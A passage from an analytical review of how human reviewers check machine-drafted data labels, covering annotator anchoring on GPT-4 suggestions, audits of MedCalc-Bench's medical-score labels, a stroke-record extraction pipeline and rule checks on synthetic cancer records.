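The suggestions had a much clearer effect on what the workers chose. Schroeder and colleagues took the majority choice of the five people who labelled each quote. Among workers who had seen no suggestions, the majority chose only 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested. When workers saw GPT-4's labels, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the labels were presented. Telling workers the suggestions came from AI did not remove the effect.

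This is anchoring, and it is a serious problem when the reviewed labels become reference labels. The researchers scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels, as a developer might when testing a model. Its F1 score was 0.47 against the labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against the labels it had influenced. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. Both scores rose because the labels had shifted towards the models' answers, not because the models had improved.

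Anchoring also changes the conclusions a dataset appears to support. Unaided workers found four quotes in which people said they had based their vaccine decisions on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's list found 19. A model trained on the second set would learn a much broader idea of what "basing decisions on data" means, and every label in that set would appear to have the support of most human reviewers.

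The usual warning signs, low agreement between reviewers and low confidence, would not reveal the problem. All five workers agreed on 8% of GPT-4's suggestions when they worked unaided and on 38% when the form highlighted those suggestions. A project that measures quality by agreement would count this as a large improvement. Workers in New York's assisted groups also reported more confidence in their answers, although they did no better on questions that tested their understanding of the task.

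The suggestions may have made the labels better, since an unaided worker facing 20 possible labels will overlook some, and a list could be a useful reminder. The experiment can't rule this out, because most of these quotes have no independently correct answer. Any project on this kind of material has the same problem, so a developer there can't tell from the approved labels alone whether reviewers corrected the model or followed it.

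Expertise does not seem to prevent anchoring. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four international policy experts labelled interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert assigned topics from a list of 20 to the paragraphs of two interviews, one with GPT-4's suggestions and one without. Average agreement with the model (Cohen's kappa) rose from 0.44 without suggestions to 0.72 with them, and it was higher with suggestions for all four experts and all four interviews.

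The experts also worked much faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96. These averages exclude one of the four experts, who was delayed by interruptions. That person was slower with suggestions, and including their times would cut the speed gain from 133% to 64%. The other three gained 18%, 133% and 280%, so the average is a poor guide to how much time another expert would save. The fastest of them covered 330 words a minute, which is faster than most people read, and may have been skimming.

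A reviewer who starts from a draft can easily miss what it leaves out. In an earlier stage, Choi and colleagues had the experts draw up the list of topics. The two who saw GPT-4's proposals mostly merged or removed them and finished with 12 topics, while the two who worked unaided finished with 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, including five that GPT-4 had not proposed in any form. One of the five was policing and surveillance, which the experts defended firmly although it came up in only about 6% of the material.

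The medication study found a small effect of the same kind. PaLM 2's drafts were over-inclusive by design, and after expert correction the labels still had about one percentage point higher recall and one point lower precision than labels that started from a human draft. Anchoring did little harm there, probably because the note usually makes clear which drug and dose the patient was taking.

Projects can avoid the problem by hiding the model's answers from the experts. The oncologists who made the reference labels for *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) never saw any model output, and blind recomputation also depends on this precaution. Hiding the answers gives up any time the draft would have saved, so it is most worthwhile for test sets, which are usually much smaller than training sets and determine how good a model appears to be.

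Even a careful project can overlook this. Pizzorno also labelled the 200 test sentences by correcting a parser's draft. The parser that drafted the ninth round scored 92% on them, which would imply errors in about 8% of attachments, but Pizzorno changed 18% in that round. The gap may only reflect differences between the two samples, but test labels biased towards a parser's output would also produce it.

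### Clinicians reviewing drafts

Most of the evidence on clinicians comes from drafts written for patient care rather than for training sets, though the reviewer's job is similar. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In the trials in real clinics, clinicians used few of the drafts and almost always had to edit the ones they used. Measured time savings were inconsistent, even though many clinicians felt the drafts reduced their workload. The drafts were generally longer than the replies clinicians write themselves, so clinicians had more to read before sending a reply.

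The time people think they save can differ from the time they actually save, which is a good reason to distrust surveys on this question. All four policy experts in Choi and colleagues' study, including the one who had been slower with a model's recommendations, said afterwards that they would like to have them.

*For the record*, a review of technology that drafts notes from recorded consultations in dentistry and other health care, gives an average editing time of 4.5 minutes per note in simulations. To show that this saves time, we would also need to know how long the same clinicians would take to write the note themselves. The review adds that the editing burden is rarely measured.

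Review catches many errors, but not all. *For the record* cites a result in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition also makes mistakes that are fairly easy to see, such as a wrong word mid-sentence, whereas a language model can write a fluent summary that leaves out a symptom without any visible gap. According to *For the record*, omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent.

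The direct way to measure how much reviewers miss is to plant known errors in the drafts and count how many go uncorrected. Rehbein and colleagues did this with linguistic annotators and found that the planted errors did not lead them to make new kinds of mistakes. Neither of the two clinical reviews gives a comparable miss rate for clinicians. A project that relies on physicians to approve synthetic records could measure its own miss rate by adding a few deliberately faulty records to each batch, which would take a few extra minutes to read.

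### Why the results differ

| Study | Reviewers | Task | Change in time with drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 3 policy experts | Topics in interviews | −57% |
| *Divide, Cache, Conquer* | 2 annotators | Emotions in text | about −33% |
| Hellwig and colleagues | 8 students with experience | Opinions in reviews | −30% |
| Goel and colleagues | 3 medical annotators | Drugs in hospital notes | −26% |
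| Belcavello and colleagues | 5 trained annotators | Frames in news | −13%, unreliable |
| Schroeder and colleagues | 410 crowdworkers | Themes in conversations | +17% to +68%, including an extra question |

Draft accuracy explains part of this. The medication drafts were mostly right and saved time, while the FrameNet drafts were mostly wrong and saved little. The 2009 experiment, the only one here that varied draft quality while keeping the task the same, also suggests that more accurate drafts save more time. The models that produced these drafts are all much less capable than those available in late 2026, so a current model would probably leave less to correct.

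Accuracy can't fully explain the time saved, though. Only 44% of GPT-4's topic labels in the policy interviews matched those of unaided experts, yet experts still worked much faster with them. A wrong label slows a reviewer only if they notice it and decide to change it. When several answers are defensible, accepting the draft is always the quickest choice, so a large time saving on a subjective task may partly reflect anchoring on the draft.

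Machine suggestions don't reliably speed up subjective tasks, though. The crowdworkers' task was about as open to interpretation as the policy experts' and had the opposite result, even though both tasks had the same number of labels and similarly weak suggestions. None of these studies had the same people do both an objective and a subjective task, so the effect of objectivity on time is untested. Objectivity matters more for quality, because a reviewer can check a dose against the note but has no comparable source for checking an emotion.

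The effect of reviewer skill is also untested. The most expert group saved the most time and the least expert group lost the most, but the groups also differed in their material, their software and how they were paid. Schroeder and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with experts and with other payment schemes.

The time a draft saves may also depend on how much of the work is entering labels. Marking 84 separate pieces of text in a hospital note takes a lot of clicking even when every decision is easy, and a draft removes most of it. Ticking a few boxes under a short quote takes very little clicking, so a suggestion only adds something to read. This explanation would fit most of the results, including the slow FrameNet work if the drafts there needed too many repairs, but no one has tested it.

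The interface is the only factor that a study tested directly with current-style language models. Schroeder and colleagues showed reviewers the same GPT-4 labels either as a list or already highlighted in the form. Both versions asked the same extra question. Reviewers took about 12 seconds less per quote with highlighting, and they were also most likely to agree unanimously with the model's suggestions.

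## Medical scores calculated from patient notes

The dataset MedCalc-Bench offers some evidence of how many errors clinicians miss when they check a machine's work. It pairs 11,100 patient notes with questions such as "What is the patient's Glasgow Coma Score?", and a language model and a set of short programs produced the reference answers. Medical professionals checked the model's work on about a tenth of the records before the dataset's release in June 2024. In *Scalably Enhancing the Clinical Validity of a Task Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had a newer model recalculate the answers for those records, and more than a quarter of its answers differed from the originals.

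*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on calculations that doctors normally do with a website or an app. It covers 55 calculators listed as popular on the website MDCalc. Of these, 36 use an equation, for example to estimate kidney function from a blood test, age and weight. The other 19 add up points for findings such as high blood pressure or a previous stroke. The test set has 1,047 records and the training set 10,053. Developers have used both, so wrong labels can teach a model wrong answers during training and cause correct answers to be marked wrong during testing.

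### From a note to a label

Most of the notes describe real patients, mainly from case reports in medical journals, so the machine-generated part is mainly the labels. GPT-3.5 searched a collection of 180,000 public notes for patients to whom each calculator applied. GPT-4 then extracted the values each calculator needs, and a script for that calculator computed the score.

The search found no usable notes for 21 calculators. For 11 of them, a program filled in templates with random but plausible values, and clinicians wrote notes for the other 10. The templates supplied 880 of the training notes. GPT-4 didn't need to extract values from these notes because the program already had them, so only an error in the script could make a score wrong.

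Ye and colleagues describe the process as two functions:

score = g(x₁, …, xₘ), where xᵢ = f(note, qᵢ)

Each qᵢ is a small question about the patient, such as "what is the sodium level?". GPT-4 served as the function f, which answers each question from the note, and g is the script. A score can be wrong because of an error in f or g, or because the note doesn't answer one of the questions.

Medical professionals verified and corrected GPT-4's values for the test set, but nobody checked them for the training set. Khandekar and colleagues do not report how many values the reviewers changed. It is also unclear whether a physician checked the scripts.

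An example in the paper's appendix shows why the values needed checking. In the search step for a man with hepatitis, GPT-3.5 gave his bilirubin, a blood measurement, as "0.34 centimeters", which is the thickness of his gallbladder wall. It gave his systolic blood pressure as 110 mmHg, but the note contains no blood pressure, and 110 was his heart rate. A unit check would catch only the first mistake.

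### One score worked by hand

The albumin-corrected anion gap helps doctors judge whether acids that routine tests don't measure are building up in the blood. It starts from the sodium level, subtracts chloride and bicarbonate, and adjusts for albumin, a blood protein:

corrected gap = sodium − (chloride + bicarbonate) + 2.5 × (4 − albumin)

One test record describes a 58-year-old man with diabetes who arrived at the hospital with dangerously acidic blood. His sodium was 136, his chloride 101 and his bicarbonate 5. His anion gap before adjustment was therefore 136 − (101 + 5) = 30, far above normal, but the label in the dataset was −2.75.

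GPT-4 had entered the patient's haemoglobin, 17.1 g/dL, as his albumin, though no living person could have an albumin level that high. The script did the arithmetic correctly with this value, giving an adjustment of 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −32.75 and a result of 30 − 32.75 = −2.75.

A range check on albumin would have caught this misreading but would not have given the right label, because the note includes no albumin level. Plausible levels, from about 2 to 5 g/dL, put the corrected gap between 27.5 and 35. A doctor would know that the gap was high but couldn't calculate the exact score, so the right label is "unknown".

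A wrong formula causes a different kind of error. The Glasgow Coma Scale measures consciousness by adding scores for eye opening, speech and movement. In one record that Ye and colleagues examined, the script had added one of the values twice, so the total would have been wrong even if the note had been read perfectly.

Some questions have no sensible answer even when every value is in the note. One record contains a question about a woman's sodium level corrected for high blood sugar, but her blood sugar was 33 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. The script calculated 141 + 0.024 × (33 − 100) = 139.392. The correction is meant for patients whose high blood sugar has drawn water into the blood and diluted the sodium, which had not happened here. A reviewer has to know this to reject the question.

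### An audit in three phases

Ye and colleagues began with an automated audit of the test set. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each note, question and label, along with the values behind the label. They let it search the web and told it to flag only errors that would matter clinically. They ran the model five separate times on each record and counted a label as a likely error if at least four runs flagged it. By this measure, 279 of the 1,047 labels (26.6%) were likely errors, spread across 40 of the 55 calculators.

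A physician then picked seven flagged records from his own specialty, read Gemini's criticism of each label, and agreed every time. This is weak evidence that Gemini's criticisms were generally right. Even if the records had been chosen at random, seven agreements out of seven would be compatible with a true agreement rate of about 60%. He also chose the records himself and read Gemini's criticisms before judging the labels, which could have biased him toward agreeing. And because he looked only at flagged records, he couldn't find errors that Gemini had missed in the others.

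In the second phase, Gemini received the note and the question without the original label, and it calculated the score using web search and a Python interpreter. If at least four of five runs gave the same answer, that answer became the new label. This produced new labels for 887 records. For the other 160, fewer than four runs agreed.

For 220 of the 887, the new score differed from the original by more than 5%. For another 66, Gemini marked the question as unanswerable. Together these make 286 disputed labels, or 27.3% of the test set. The figure was 32.2% in the first version of the paper, which left the 160 undecided records out of the total.

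A disputed label only means that two machine-made answers differ, so neither percentage is an error rate. The 5% rule is also strict for small whole numbers, since scores of 4 and 5 differ by 20%. But two answers can agree because both contain the same mistake, and the undecided records were probably harder than average. The similar totals from the two phases mean little, because both used the same model.

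Gemini also recalculated about half of the unchecked training set. It found 5.7% of those questions unanswerable, compared with 7.4% in the test set that people had checked. The comparison is rough because the two sets cover different calculators, but the human check evidently left many unanswerable questions in the test set.

In the third phase, three physicians, from paediatrics, anaesthesiology and oncology, recomputed 50 disputed scores without seeing either label. They worked on calculators from their own fields and could answer that a score was impossible to calculate. Only one physician handled each case.

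When physicians recomputed the scores blind, Ye and colleagues counted a label as matching if it differed from the physician's answer by no more than 5%, or one point for whole-number scores below 20. By that rule, the new labels matched the physicians' answers in 37 of the 50 cases (74%) and the original labels in 10 (20%). In at least three cases, the physician's answer matched neither label.

### What the 50 cases can and can't show

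Across the whole dataset, the original labels are wrong less than 80% of the time and the new ones are probably right more than 74% of the time, because both figures come from the worst disputes. The team ranked the 286 disputed labels by the size of the disagreement, with "unknown" answers at the top, and took the 50 cases from that list. A label that is off by a factor of ten is likely to be a mistake, whereas one that is off by 6% may reflect a defensible choice, so the ranking favoured cases in which the original label was bad. It also left out the 601 records on which the two sets of labels agreed.

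If the 50 cases were typical of all 286 disputes, and both labels were right whenever they agreed, the original labels would be right for about three quarters of the 887 records and the new ones for about 92%. These figures are rough, because the first assumption understates the accuracy of the original labels and the second overstates the accuracy of both sets.

Ye and colleagues make a similar estimate using the average size of the error. In the cases with a numerical answer, the original labels differed from the physicians' answers by an average of 72.7%, and the new labels by 20.1%. For the whole test set, they estimate average errors of 19.8% for the original labels and at most 9.3% for the new ones. This calculation assumes that the two labels are within 5% of each other in all 761 undisputed records, but 160 of those records have no new label, so the assumption is not guaranteed to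 hold.

An earlier clean-up found far fewer problems. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) checked the test set by hand, and a board-certified clinician re-audited every record they questioned. They removed 108 of 1,048 records, or about 10%. Their figure is lower partly because a reader who sees a plausible score has little reason to recalculate it.

The share of wrong labels may well lie between the two results. The physicians' answers contradicted 40 of the 50 original labels they covered. If they also rejected half of the other 236 disputed labels, the total would be 158 wrong labels, or 15% of the test set, not counting any errors that the recomputation missed.

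The physicians' answers are also uncertain, since two careful physicians could answer the same question differently. Many notes follow a patient through weeks of visits, and the question often doesn't specify which day's values to use. Scoring rules also change. Under older US guidance, 70 mg of methadone a day counted as 840 mg of morphine, while the current conversion factor gives 329 mg.

Only one physician handled each case, so nobody can tell a physician's mistake from a different but defensible answer. Physicians make mistakes in this kind of work. Ye and colleagues cite a study of heart-risk scores in which a language model combined with scoring rules was more accurate than physicians.

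### Two copies of one model

The team also tested whether the disputed labels matter for training. It trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 records in the same order. The only difference was that one copy learned from the original labels and the other from Gemini's new ones.

The method was reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and a reward for each answer steers what it learns. For every question the model wrote eight answers, each of which earned

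R = 0.1F + 0.9C

F is 1 if the answer has the required format, C is 1 if the answer is close enough to the label, and each is otherwise 0. Training then made answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely and the rest less likely.

A wrong label has little effect in this scheme unless the model sometimes makes the same mistake. Suppose a training record carried the anion-gap label of −2.75. If none of the eight answers comes to −2.75, each scores 0.1 for its format, so none beats the average and the model learns nothing from the record. But if one answer repeats the label's error of mistaking haemoglobin for albumin, it scores 1.0 against an average of about 0.21, and training pushes the model towards that misreading and away from the other seven answers.

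| Test questions | Graded against | Trained on new labels | Trained on original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 disputed cases | Physicians' answers | 51.9% | 38.4% |
| 887 test records | Gemini's new labels | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| MedCalc-Bench Verified, a later edition | That edition's labels | 63.0–64.2% | 61.6–62.3% |
| MedCalc-Bench v1.2, another later edition | That edition's labels | 63.1–64.1% | 62.9–63.0% |
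| MedQA, multiple-choice medical questions | MedQA's answers | 78.4–79.2% | 78.2% |

(The ranges cover two settings for how the model picks its words.)

The copy trained on the new labels did better on every test. On the 887 records it led by 8.7 points before rounding, and it stayed ahead when the team varied the training settings. However, Gemini had produced both that copy's training labels and the labels used for grading, so a copy trained to reproduce Gemini's labels would score well on this test even where those labels were wrong.

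The gap was wider, at 13.5 points, when measured against the physicians' answers, which are a fairer standard. But that is only about seven of 50 cases, all from the most extreme disputes.

Much of the advantage may come from learning when to reply "unknown". Both copies could give that reply, but only training on the new labels rewarded it, because the original labels always contained an answer. "Unknown" was the right reply for 66 of the 887 test records, or 7.4 percentage points, nearly as large as the whole gap. It was probably also right for up to 16 of the 50 physician-labelled cases, since the physicians gave a number in only 34.

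A model that gives no score instead of making one up is safer, but not necessarily better at calculating. The results on the two later editions of MedCalc-Bench fit this explanation, because the task was the same but the advantage was at most 1.9 points. Ye and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to differences between the datasets and to the limited capacity of a small model.

No physician edited any of the 4,593 training labels. The experiment therefore shows the value of more accurate labels, however they are produced, but it can't show whether physician editing would have produced better ones. The physicians' 50 answers provided the only evidence, apart from Gemini's own output, that the new labels were an improvement.

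The flawed labels were still useful for training. When Khandekar and colleagues trained the small model Mistral-7B on the unchecked training set, its test accuracy rose from 10.8% to 49.2%. The test labels had similar faults, so some of that gain may come from the model learning to repeat the mistakes.

### Errors in shared code

In March 2026, another audit examined the scripts instead of the records. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, compared all 55 scripts with the publications and guidelines they are based on and fixed over 20 errors. One researcher did the work over four weekends, using AI models for much of the checking and coding.

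Some of the errors were large. The script for opioid doses used a factor of 0.13 for fentanyl patches where current guidance gives 2.4, so a patch that releases 25 micrograms an hour counted as about 3 mg of morphine a day instead of 60 mg. In the Charlson Comorbidity Index, which adds up a patient's long-term illnesses, a programmer had typed "liver_diease" for "liver_disease", so no patient got points for liver disease.

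Clinicians wrote the 20 test notes for the Charlson index and supplied the values themselves, but the script could still give those records a wrong label. Expert validation of one part of a record does not cover the parts that a program adds afterwards.

Errors in shared code take much less work to repair than misreadings. One formula for kidney function had the wrong coefficient for men, and the training set contains 519 notes for that calculator. Once someone corrects the coefficient, a computer can recalculate all the affected scores in seconds. By contrast, replacing the haemoglobin value in the anion-gap record corrects only that record. A better prompt might prevent some misreadings, but a person or a model still has to reread each note.

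A team with few expert hours should therefore check the scripts before the records. Otherwise its physicians may spend their time finding the same coding error over and over. Non-specialists can do much of the script checking because the formulas are public.

Some fixes do require clinical judgment. For example, Krohn-Grimberghe replaced a liver score called MELD-Na with its successor, MELD 3.0. A physician has to decide which version a dataset should use, but only once for all the records that use the score.

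None of the audits counts how many wrong labels came from scripts and how many from misreadings. Krohn-Grimberghe gives limited evidence on this for MedCalc-Bench Verified, the corrected edition. A strong model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, was tested on 198 questions that a weaker model had got wrong, and it missed 58. Krohn-Grimberghe traced 19 of those misses to faults in the labels or the grading, and 10 of the 19 to a single mismatched variable name in one script.

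The name "Verified" therefore slightly overstates how well the records were checked. Ye and colleagues add that, as of January 2026, the release notes did not explain how the records were verified. The choice of edition can also change a model's score more than the choice of model. In their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.6% on the original test set and 80.5% on version 1.2. Version 1.2 replaced about 70% of the records, so corrected labels explain only part of the difference.

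Newer models make both kinds of error too. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, had GPT-5.5 write all 55 scripts and a small model read the notes. The system answered 86.7% of the Verified test questions correctly. Of its 146 wrong answers, 80 involved a misread value and 66 came from the scripts or from details such as rounding and date format.

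One script written by GPT-5.5 searched for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Because "hydrocortisone" contains "cortisone", the script treated hydrocortisone as cortisone, a weaker drug, and converted the dose wrongly. Swapping the two searches would correct every such case. GPT-5.5 had tested each script on eight randomly chosen training records, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that eight records may not reach every branch of the code.

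The misreadings are harder to settle. In one, the model did not infer high cholesterol from a 47-year-old man's use of atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The reference label counts high cholesterol as a risk factor and gives him a heart score of 5 instead of 4. But he had diabetes, and guidelines recommend such drugs for most people over 40 with diabetes whatever their cholesterol level, so a cardiologist might well accept the model's answer.

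### Physician time

Ye and colleagues report that the main training comparison used 144 hours of computing on graphics processors, but not how long the physicians worked. They write only that labelling the rest of the test set would take "an order of magnitude more clinician time". Without the physicians' hours, readers can't calculate what each corrected label cost.

The notes average about 530 words, and a calculator can need as many as 31 values, so 10 minutes per score is a reasonable guess. The table uses that guess and the $100 an hour assumed earlier to give a rough sense of the cost.

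| Records to recalculate by hand | Number | Physician hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cases the physicians did | 50 | 8 | $830 |
| All disputed test records | 286 | 48 | $4,800 |
| The whole test set | 1,047 | 175 | $17,500 |
| The whole training set | 10,053 | 1,676 | $168,000 |

These costs are for one physician per record. A second opinion on every score would double them, but a team could save money by getting one only when the first physician disagreed with the machine-generated score.

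Recalculating only the disputed records would cut the cost of checking the test set by 73%, but it would miss any error that both sets of labels share. In the training set, the 880 template notes would take about 147 hours to check. A physician could skip nearly all of these notes, because their values are known and a correct script would give a correct score.

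## Stroke and cancer records checked by rules before clinicians

Automatic checks are cheap, so it makes sense to run them first and give clinicians only the records that remain. In *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) report how accurate their data was after each step of such a process. They used a small language model to extract facts from the notes of 1,166 people who came to a South Korean emergency department with a suspected stroke. The notes were real, and only the labels came from the model.

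The model, Llama 3 8B, ran on a single workstation, so the hospital did not have to send patient data to an outside company. It had already been trained on 450 other notes annotated by clinicians. For each patient, it recorded conditions such as hypertension and diabetes, and scores such as the NIHSS, which rates stroke severity from 0 to 42.

### Accuracy after each check

| Step | Errors it targets | Accuracy afterwards |
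|---|---|---|
| Model's first answer | – | 64.9% |
| Format and range rules | Impossible scores, invalid answers, implausible dates | 74.8% |
| Comparison with passages from the note | Values the note doesn't support | 86.0% |
| Similarity flag | Unusual combinations of values | – (only selects records) |
| Review by two clinicians | Ambiguous wording, timing, abbreviations | 97.0% |

The rules are short scripts. One requires the NIHSS to be a whole number from 0 to 42, another allows only "yes", "no" or "unknown" for a diagnosis, and others check for implausible dates. They raised accuracy by about ten points, probably by correcting the format of answers. A script can change "Y" to "yes", but it can't recover the real score if the model gives an NIHSS of 55. Kim and colleagues don't explain what happened to such values.

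Rules also miss any wrong value that falls within the permitted range. They only reduced the average error in NIHSS scores from 2.0 points to 1.8, which is still large given that the median patient scored 3. Checking against the note reduced the error to 1.1, and the clinicians' review reduced it further to 0.85.

To check a value, software found the three passages in the note most similar to it, and the model reread them and confirmed or corrected its answer. If no passage was similar enough, the record went to the clinicians. This check should remove values that have no basis in the note, but it is less useful when a passage is ambiguous, because the same model may misread it twice.

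The similarity check compared each patient's full set of values with 200 validated records from an earlier project and flagged the least similar records. It was meant to catch odd combinations, such as a clot-dissolving drug for a patient with a recorded contraindication to it. But real patients can also have unusual combinations, and 35 of the 93 flagged records contained no errors.

Most of the errors the clinicians found took careful reading to catch. Ambiguous descriptions accounted for 45%, and confusion about timing, such as whether an old diagnosis still applied, for 28%. Another 18% involved abbreviations such as "CA", which can mean cancer or cardiac arrest. Only 9% were values the model had made up.

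### The unexplained part of the final gain

The two reviewers were an emergency physician and a neurologist. They read all the flagged records and a random sample of the rest.

| Records | Total | Reviewed | With at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the similarity check | 93 | 93 | 58 (62%) |
| Flagged because no passage matched | 14 | 14 | 11 (79%) |
| Not flagged | 1,059 | 182 | 7 (3.8%) |
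| All | 1,166 | 289 | 76 |

Accuracy rose by 11 points at this step, but the reviewers' corrections can't account for all of that. If accuracy means the share of records with no errors, an 11-point rise requires about 128 corrected records. The reviewers found errors in only 76, or 6.5% of the total, so correcting them would add 6.5 points. If accuracy means the share of correct fields, the corrections would add at most 6.5 points, even if every field in those 76 records had been wrong.

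The reviewers' counts do fit the final figure of 97.0%. If 3.8% of the unflagged records contained an error, there were about 41 faulty records among them and 110 in the whole dataset. Correcting 76 would leave 34, for an accuracy of 97.1%. The same calculation gives an accuracy of 90.6% before the review, not the reported 86.0%. The match with the final figure may be a coincidence, since it depends on only seven errors in the random sample and assumes that accuracy was counted by record.

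Further training may also have contributed to the gain. The team kept training the model on the confirmed errors, and an improved model could have corrected records that nobody reviewed. However, Kim and colleagues do not report running the new version on the 1,166 records again. If they did, they tested it partly on records it had learned from. Corrections to the records the clinicians read can account for at most 6.5 of the 11 points, and the paper doesn't give enough information to explain the full gain.

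They also report that the further training cut the model's "hallucination rate" from 9% to 2.4%. The 9% appears to be the share of the 76 errors in which the model made something up, or about seven errors. They don't say what the 2.4% is a share of.

The description of the review is inconsistent too. It says that both clinicians were "blinded to the model outputs", but also that they compared the model's values with the notes and marked each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous. They probably saw the values, so anchoring could have led them to miss errors despite their high agreement (a kappa of 0.89). The random sample was also larger than described, at 17% of the unflagged records instead of 10%, but this does no harm.

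### What the flags could save

The flags worked well as triage. They picked out 9% of the records, and by the estimate above those contained 63% of the faulty ones. A hospital that reviewed only flagged records would leave about 41 faulty ones, or 3.5% of the total. (Similarity is only one way to choose records; other projects look for disagreement between models.)

Kim and colleagues did not time the reviews, but they say extracting such data by hand typically takes 15 to 30 minutes per patient. At that rate, one clinician would need 292 to 583 hours for all 1,166 patients, which would cost $29,000 to $58,000 at the $100 an hour assumed earlier. Redoing only the 107 flagged records from scratch would take 27 to 54 hours and cost at most $5,400.

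A hospital starting from nothing would also have to annotate the 450 training notes, which would take one clinician another 113 to 225 hours at the same rate. It would need a library of validated records for the similarity check as well. The study saved no clinician time, because two clinicians had already annotated all 1,166 records to provide the reference labels.

The team could also have used those reference labels to test whether the clinicians' corrections improved predictions of patient outcomes, which is a more important question. It used the extracted data to train a model that predicts which patients will be dead or disabled three months later. The model reached an AUROC of 0.816, meaning that if you pick one patient with a poor outcome and one with a good outcome, it gives the first a higher risk about 82% of the time. But the team did not train the same model on the unreviewed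 data or on the reference labels, so the effect of the corrections on its predictions is unknown. Either comparison would have needed no more clinician time.

### Cancer stage as a fixed table

Rules can catch more errors when one part of a record determines another. Doctors describe the extent of a cancer with three values: T for the size and local spread of the tumour, N for nearby lymph nodes, and M for metastasis, or spread to distant parts of the body. A fixed table converts the three values into a stage from I to IV. A patient with distant metastases (M1) always has stage IV cancer, so software can reject a record that pairs M1 with stage II without any other information about the patient.

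Challa, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation*, tested such checks on wholly synthetic records. Three language models invented lung cancer patients, each starting from one of the 32 combinations of T, N and M. A record entered the training set only if it passed three checks:

- **Completeness:** every required field has content, including the staging, tumour type, treatment and a written narrative.
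- **Terminology:** the record contains at least one term from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary.
- **Staging logic:** a patient with M1 is at stage IV, and the stage isn't blank if T, N and M are all present.

In an unfiltered batch of 512 records, 29.9% were incomplete and 20.1% failed the staging check. In another batch of 512, the completeness check rejected 148 records, the terminology check rejected 24 more, and the staging check rejected none of the remaining 340.

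The staging check rejected no records because it ran after the completeness check. On its own, it would have rejected 117 of the 512 records, all of which the completeness check had already removed. If the staging check had run first, the completeness check would have removed only 31 more.

Some overlap is inevitable because a blank stage fails both checks. Challa and colleagues don't report how many of the staging failures were blanks rather than contradictions, so the 20.1% may overstate how often the models produced contradictory staging. They also ran a fuller set of staging rules on the complete records and found no contradictions there either.

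All 148 incomplete records came from one model, ClinicalCamel, which had extra training on medical text but filled in every field in only about a fifth of its records. All 128 of GPT-4o's records passed all three checks. A team could have avoided most of the rejections by first trying each model on a few dozen records and dropping ClinicalCamel.

All 24 terminology failures came from Llama 3.3, which had no such failures in three other batches of 192 records. Its records averaged about 30 recognised terms per 100 words, so it is surprising that 24 of them contained none. A temporary fault in the online service that looks up the terms could explain this.

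It would also weaken the study's finding that giving Llama abstracts of medical papers raised its pass rate from 87.5% to 100%. Llama had reached 100% without them in the other batches. ClinicalCamel's pass rate fell from 22.9% to 13.8% with the abstracts.

None of the three checks compares the coded values with the narrative. Challa and colleagues give the example of a note that assigns T2 N0 M0 to a patient whose cancer has reached the lymph nodes in the chest. N0 means no nearby nodes are affected, so the note is wrong. If the spread appears only in the narrative, the record would pass all three checks. A reader with some knowledge of cancer would notice the problem, but the study reports no review by clinicians.

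### Results on real cancer notes

Challa and colleagues tested whether the checks improved a trained model by training five copies of Llama 3 8B, each on a different set of synthetic records, to read T, N and M from a note. On 737 real lung cancer notes, no copy beat always giving the most common answer for T, N or M. On 3,161 real notes covering a mix of cancers, all five got T right 59% to 62% of the time, compared with 35% for always giving the most common answer.

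The table shows macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the different values so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

| Checks applied to training records | Records | Lung, T | Lung, N | Mixed, T | Mixed, N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Completeness | 361 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Completeness and terminology | 360 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
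| All three | 340 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| All three, with abstracts | 310 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The checks made little difference for T. For N, two of the copies trained on checked records did noticeably better, but the copy in the last row did not, even though its records had passed the same three checks, so the gain may be due to chance. Each copy was trained only once, although training takes about a minute. Challa and colleagues say repeated runs are the first thing they would add.

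Removing faulty records at least did no visible harm, although it shrank the training set by 30% to 40%. The bigger problem was probably that the synthetic notes didn't resemble real ones. They all came from the same templates, and half of the invented patients had distant metastases, but most of the real patients did not. Checking individual records would not correct either fault.

### Do impossible records harm the trained model?

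The largest study on this question, *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* (Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues, 2025), covers synthetic tables in which each row describes a patient. The researchers started with 12 real datasets, including hospital discharges and a birth registry. They made 6,354 training sets by varying which columns they included, and trained seven kinds of generator on each. They then counted the synthetic patients who matched nobody in the full real dataset and called these "hallucinations".

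The median share of unmatched patients was 99.1%, but this share hardly affected how well models trained on the synthetic data predicted outcomes for real patients. For most generators, the effect was not significant. In the worst case, AUROC fell by 0.0002 for each percentage point increase in the share, so going from no unmatched patients to 100% would lower AUROC by about 0.02.

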